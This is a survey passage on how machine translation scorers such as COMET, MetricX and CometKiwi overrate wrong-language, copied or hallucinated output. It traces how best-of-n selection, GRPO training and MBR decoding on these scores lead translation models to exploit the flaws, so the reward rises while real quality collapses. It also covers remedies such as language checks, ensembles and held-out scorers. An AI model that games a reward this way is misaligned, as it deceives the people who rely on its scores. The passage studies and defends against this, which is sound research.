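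Including one scorer that catches the error may not be enough either. BLEURT-20, an older trained scorer that uses a reference, lowers its score for wrong-language text by 0.73 of the interquartile range of its WMT scores. CometKiwi raises its score by 0.77 on the same scale. An equal average of the two would change by

(−0.73 + 0.77) / 2 = +0.02

The average of the two scores would barely depend on the language. With MetricX-23-QE in place of CometKiwi, it would favor the wrong language by about 0.22. Averaging lets one scorer's strong preference for the wrong language cancel the other's correct preference. A developer could instead use the lower of the two scores, or let a separate language check overrule both.

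### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

If scorers depend heavily on patterns in their training data, they should do worse on texts unlike it. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested this with MQM annotations of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. On these texts, agreement with annotators fell much more for scorers fine-tuned on human ratings than for word-overlap measures or pretrained models without such fine-tuning. Because the pretrained models held up better, the weakness seems to come from fine-tuning on WMT ratings rather than from gaps in the encoders' knowledge of medical language. The same weakness may have contributed to the WMT25 results, where untrained measures led at the segment level on unusually difficult texts.

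Zouhar and colleagues showed how a scorer can learn an irrelevant pattern. They retrained COMET with the WMT year written in front of each translation. Average human scores in the training data had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. The retrained model scored the same test translations 0.737 on average when they were all tagged 2019, and 0.749 when they were all tagged 2021. The year doesn't affect whether a translation is correct, but knowing it helps slightly in predicting every score in the training data, whereas recognizing a rare error helps predict very few.

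Languages with few or no ratings are harder to score. AfriCOMET uses an encoder adapted to African languages, but it was trained on ratings of translations in other languages and remained unreliable for Twi and Luo. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 annotations for 13 African language pairs and added most of them to the training data. The resulting scorer, also called SSA-COMET, agreed with annotators significantly better than AfriCOMET did, with especially large gains on Twi, Luo and Yoruba. It was competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model they tested. Human ratings for these languages evidently gave the scorer information that an adapted encoder alone had not.

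The annotators scored translations from 0 to 100 and labelled additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text, but SSA-COMET learns only from the scores. It may therefore miss the same kinds of errors as other regression scorers.

Cleaning the data may have made some errors even rarer. Li and colleagues discarded translations that annotators rated among the worst 20% but ranked in the top 20% for character overlap with the reference. Many of these were probably annotation mistakes, but the same filter could discard a translation that matches the reference except for one wrong number or name. A scorer needs such examples to learn that shared wording doesn't guarantee the right meaning. They also left out GPT-4o's output for Ewe and Wolof because the model had refused to translate more than half of the time. This was sensible for a translation dataset, but it removed examples that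 could have taught the scorer to recognize refusals.

*AfriScience-MT* (2026) calls SSA-COMET the strongest learned scorer reported for sub-Saharan African languages and uses it as the main measure for translations of scientific texts, with chrF alongside. SSA-COMET's African ratings all come from news, so they don't cover scientific writing. Given the biomedical results, SSA-COMET shouldn't automatically be trusted over chrF when the two disagree.

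## What happens when a system is trained on the score

If a translation system returns French instead of English once in a hundred sentences, a scorer that overrates the French barely changes the system's average score. The same flaw can ruin a system trained on the score, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the scorer overrates. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality as judged by people has stopped improving.

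### Choosing the best of n

Suppose a system translates each sentence n times and keeps the candidate with the highest score. One candidate in a hundred is in French, which is worth 0 to the reader, but the scorer gives it 95. The true quality of the other candidates is uniformly distributed between 70 and 90, and the scorer scores each one exactly.

A single French candidate beats all the others, so the chance that French wins is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

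| Candidates per sentence | French wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 88.3 | 81.0 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 90.9 | 64.8 |
| 128 | 72.4% | 93.6 | 24.8 |

With one candidate, the scorer overstates the system's quality by only a point. Choosing among four candidates improves the translations because the scorer ranks the English ones well. With 128 candidates, most of the output is useless even though the average score is the highest in the table.

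Each round of training repeats the selection. If the system learned to reproduce its winning outputs exactly, with the best of eight chosen each round, the share of French would rise from 1% to 8%, then 47%, then 99%. Real systems reproduce their training data less exactly, but an error can still stay rare for a while and then quickly appear in most outputs.

### Quality estimation as a reward

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of this. The researchers used quality estimation as the reward because it needs no reference translations, and trained two older models, Llama 2 and NLLB. In each round, the model generated eight candidate translations for each source sentence, the scorer picked the best one, and the model trained on those picks. The researchers measured quality separately with BLEURT, which compares the output with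 a reference translation.

During training with a COMET quality-estimation model as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings. BLEURT fell from the start in one of these settings and rose before falling in the other two.

The scorer rated two faulty translations of one Chinese phrase above the correct English, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", which got 2.84. A version that went on to list five pieces of advice about responsible drinking got 5.60, and a German translation got 4.58. He et al. sorted the common faults into outputs of the wrong length (including repetition) and outputs in the wrong language (including copies of the source). Both kinds were rare early in training but could surge late. He et al. also saw hallucinations.

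They added two simple checks as a remedy. If the ratio of the output's length to the source's fell outside a set range, or a language identifier detected the wrong language, the candidate got a reward of minus infinity and so could not be chosen. The table shows the worst case, NLLB translating between English, Ukrainian and Czech.

| NLLB model | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 71.2 | 59.4 |
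| Trained on the score alone | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| Trained on the score with both checks | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET's score rose slightly as the translations collapsed, even though it had a reference translation to compare against. He et al. inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors, which both COMET and the related quality-estimation model tend to miss. A developer using COMET to check the reward would have seen a small improvement.

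Professional translators then compared Llama 2 before and after training with the checks. The trained model's translation was as good or better in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. This is decent evidence that training on a score can help, though the percentages include ties. The comparison is a weak test of the checks themselves, because training without them had also raised BLEURT in these directions.

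The checks miss errors in output that has a normal length and is in the right language. He et al. say they did not address hallucinations, which are hard to detect automatically.

### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Two later studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which learns from all the candidates instead of only the winner. It converts each candidate's reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

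and makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely. The division has an awkward consequence. If seven of eight candidates tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether it leads by 10 points or by 0.01. A scorer therefore doesn't have to overrate an error by much for the system to learn it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows the drift.

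In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate colloquial video subtitles. They trained the reward model on pairs of translations, always labelling GPT-4o's as better than Qwen's, and it distinguished the two with 99.5% accuracy. Qwen's reward rose throughout GRPO training, but it ended up translating worse than a system trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. Its output had begun to include translations of lines that were not in the source.

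The high accuracy was misleading because it applied only to Qwen's original output. As training changed the system, the reward model had to score translations unlike any it had been trained on. A length check would probably also have missed the invented lines, since Li and colleagues noticed no marked abnormality in length.

Their solution is to alternate between training the translation system and retraining the reward model. After each round, they collect the system's new translations and retrain the reward model to rank them below GPT-4o's. Training was unstable when the reward model learned only from these preferences, so it also learns to predict BLEU. Li and colleagues report significant gains over their baselines. On subtitles, though, they measured quality with CometKiwi and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had also written the translations that the system was learning to match.

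*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24 without references as the reward to improve translation into languages with few parallel texts. MetricX-24 was a stronger scorer than those used as rewards earlier, but it had similar faults. Its scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX-24 gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to a version still in English, and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training. Models trained on such scores could end up just repeating the source.

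Liu and colleagues' reward, WALAR, gives −25 to any output in the wrong language. Other outputs get

reward = MetricX + 20 × F

where F measures how many words match between the two texts. An aligner pairs up words with similar vectors, and F is twice the number of pairs divided by the total number of words in both texts.

The German train sentence has 14 words and its full English translation has 13. If the aligner finds 12 pairs, F is 24 / 27 = 0.89. Adding "and public holidays" lowers F to 24 / 30 = 0.80 and the reward by 1.8 points. Dropping "except on Sundays" removes two pairs and three words, which lowers F to 20 / 24 = 0.83 and the reward by 1.1 points. Changing platform 7 to platform 9 doesn't affect the reward if the aligner still pairs the two digits, as it may well do.

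The word-matching term could also encourage the system to mix languages, because words copied from the source match perfectly. The language identifier alone did not reliably catch this mixing, so Liu and colleagues added a second tool that finds and masks the foreign passages first.

Training with the repaired reward raised LLaMAX3-8B's average score over 1,414 language directions from 57.3 to 67.0 under a Gemini judge and from 17.3 to 19.5 on spBLEU. Neither measure was part of the reward, but the Gemini score depended on the same language identifier as the reward, because outputs the identifier rejected got the minimum score. A wrong-language output that the identifier missed would have escaped the penalty in both the reward and the Gemini score.

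### Selecting without training

A developer can also leave the translation system unchanged and use the scorer only to choose among its outputs. In reranking, quality estimation scores each candidate and the highest wins. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, uses a reference-based scorer and lets the other candidates stand in for the missing reference:

score of h = average of u(source, h, h′) over the other candidates h′

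Here u is the scorer. The method selects the candidate most similar to the rest, on the theory that correct content recurs across candidates while errors vary.

That theory depends on the scorer detecting the errors. Suppose four of five candidates have platform 7 and one has platform 9, and the scorer takes off 0.01 for a different digit. The wrong candidate disagrees with all four others, so it loses 0.01 on average. Each correct one disagrees with one of four and loses 0.0025. If the wrong candidate's wording adds 0.01 more to its average score than the others' wording adds to theirs, it scores highest.

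Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) showed in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that MBR decoding is useful for finding scorers' blind spots. They sampled 100 translations per sentence between German and English and used different scorers to select one. COMET selected a translation in which a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970, and another that misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene". A manual check found that 4.4% of the numbers were wrong in translations selected with BLEU, 7.2% with a COMET trained on direct assessments and 16.6% with one trained on MQM scores. The samples were the same for all three, so the difference comes from the scorers.

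Amrhein and Sennrich then changed one thing at a time in a good translation. Altering a number lowered the first COMET model's score by 0.037 on average, altering a name by 0.068, and altering an ordinary noun by 0.232. The penalties grew when they compared against human translations instead of samples, but the penalty for a number was still less than a fifth of that for a noun. Such small penalties were enough to pick out the correct translation in the 2021 WMT test, where only the number differed, but they often aren't enough among 100 samples that differ in many ways. Retraining COMET on artificial number and name errors helped only partly.

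### Bias towards the scorer used

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared many scorers by using them to select from 128 candidates per sentence, generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro. "No selection" in the table means greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

| Chosen by | MetricX-23 (lower is better) | xCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
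|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each scorer gives the best scores to its own choices. MetricX-23 and xCOMET-XXL also rate each other's choices well above the unselected output, but this agreement was not reliable evidence of better translations. In human MQM annotation of six language pairs, selecting with one scorer generally brought no improvement over greedy decoding, and in four cases the annotators found the selected translations significantly worse.

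Earlier human evaluations had favoured MBR with a single scorer. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came from better fluency and style, and that newer language models are already so fluent that they have little room to improve. Accuracy got worse for most language pairs. In one example, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet, but both MetricX and xCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the item is out of stock.

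### Metric-tuned systems at WMT25

Many competing systems now use scorers in their training or selection, so the scorers end up rating systems that were tuned to score well on them. Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their system-level test on only the systems very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Scorer | All systems (SPA) | Without likely tuned systems (SPA) | Change |
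|---|---|---|---|
| sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| Polyic-3 (COMET variant) | 0.607 | 0.699 | +0.092 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 | +0.002 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | −0.002 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

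The COMET variants improved, while string-based scorers and strong LLM judges hardly changed. An easier set of systems can't fully explain this, because chrF and GPT-4.1 would then have improved too. But some of the change is probably noise, since Command R7B, a small language model that nobody is likely to tune on, lost 0.090.

Sentinel-cand shows the largest gain, even though it is only a probe and an unlikely target for tuning. It has the same pretrained encoder as COMET-22 and also learned from WMT scores, so systems tuned on COMET may have picked up habits of wording that both models overrate. Tuning doesn't explain all of COMET-22's weakness in 2025, because COMET-22 remains behind chrF even when the tuned systems are excluded.

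Training on the score can affect which systems reach human evaluation. WMT has too many entrants to annotate them all, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automatic ranking helped choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For most pairs, the ranking averaged three trained scorers and two LLM judges. From English to Czech, Laniqo beat Claude 4 on all three trained scorers, but the judges put Claude 4 ahead by 11 and 13 points out of 100, and the two systems finished almost level. Tuning on a trained scorer would produce this pattern, although the ranking doesn't record how Laniqo was built. The LLM judges were included to counter such tuning, but some entrants had used one of the same judging methods, GEMBA, as their reward.

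### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Checks for length, language and word coverage take little compute, and they prevented the worst collapses. But they catch only faults that someone has already noticed and can write a program to detect. A wrong name in a complete translation passes all of them, and a short invented phrase may too.

Human evaluation gives the strongest support to using several scorers. Kovacs and colleagues had each scorer rank the 128 candidates, then chose the candidate with the best average rank. An ensemble of neural scorers and word-overlap measures significantly beat greedy decoding in the MQM annotation and was the best system in five of six language pairs. In the seller example, CometKiwi and COMET-22 gave lower scores to the translation that MetricX and xCOMET-XXL scored highly. An ensemble still makes the mistakes its members share, such as overrating a related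 language.

A held-out scorer, one that plays no part in training, helps developers decide when to stop training. *CRPO* (2025), which trains translation models with COMET as the reward, adds BLEURT to its evaluation because COMET scores could be too closely tied to that reward. The choice of held-out scorer matters because, as He and colleagues warn, over-optimising one scorer can inflate the scores of another trained on the same data. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) examines this interference systematically. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, selecting translations with the scorer used to evaluate them, or a related one, can severely distort scores for individual translations and weaken their agreement with human judgment. BLEURT did better than most neural scorers in Kovacs and colleagues' experiment, where it rated the translations chosen by MetricX and xCOMET-XXL slightly below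 the unselected output. However, BLEURT would no longer be independent once developers began to tune on it.

That leaves human evaluation, which is too slow and expensive to run at every step. He et al. could afford it for only one language pair, and Kovacs et al. had only one annotator per translation. Human evaluation is also more informative when it separates errors by category. On Chinese user reviews, selecting translations with MetricX cut the average MQM penalty for fluency from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36, and an overall score would show only the net loss.
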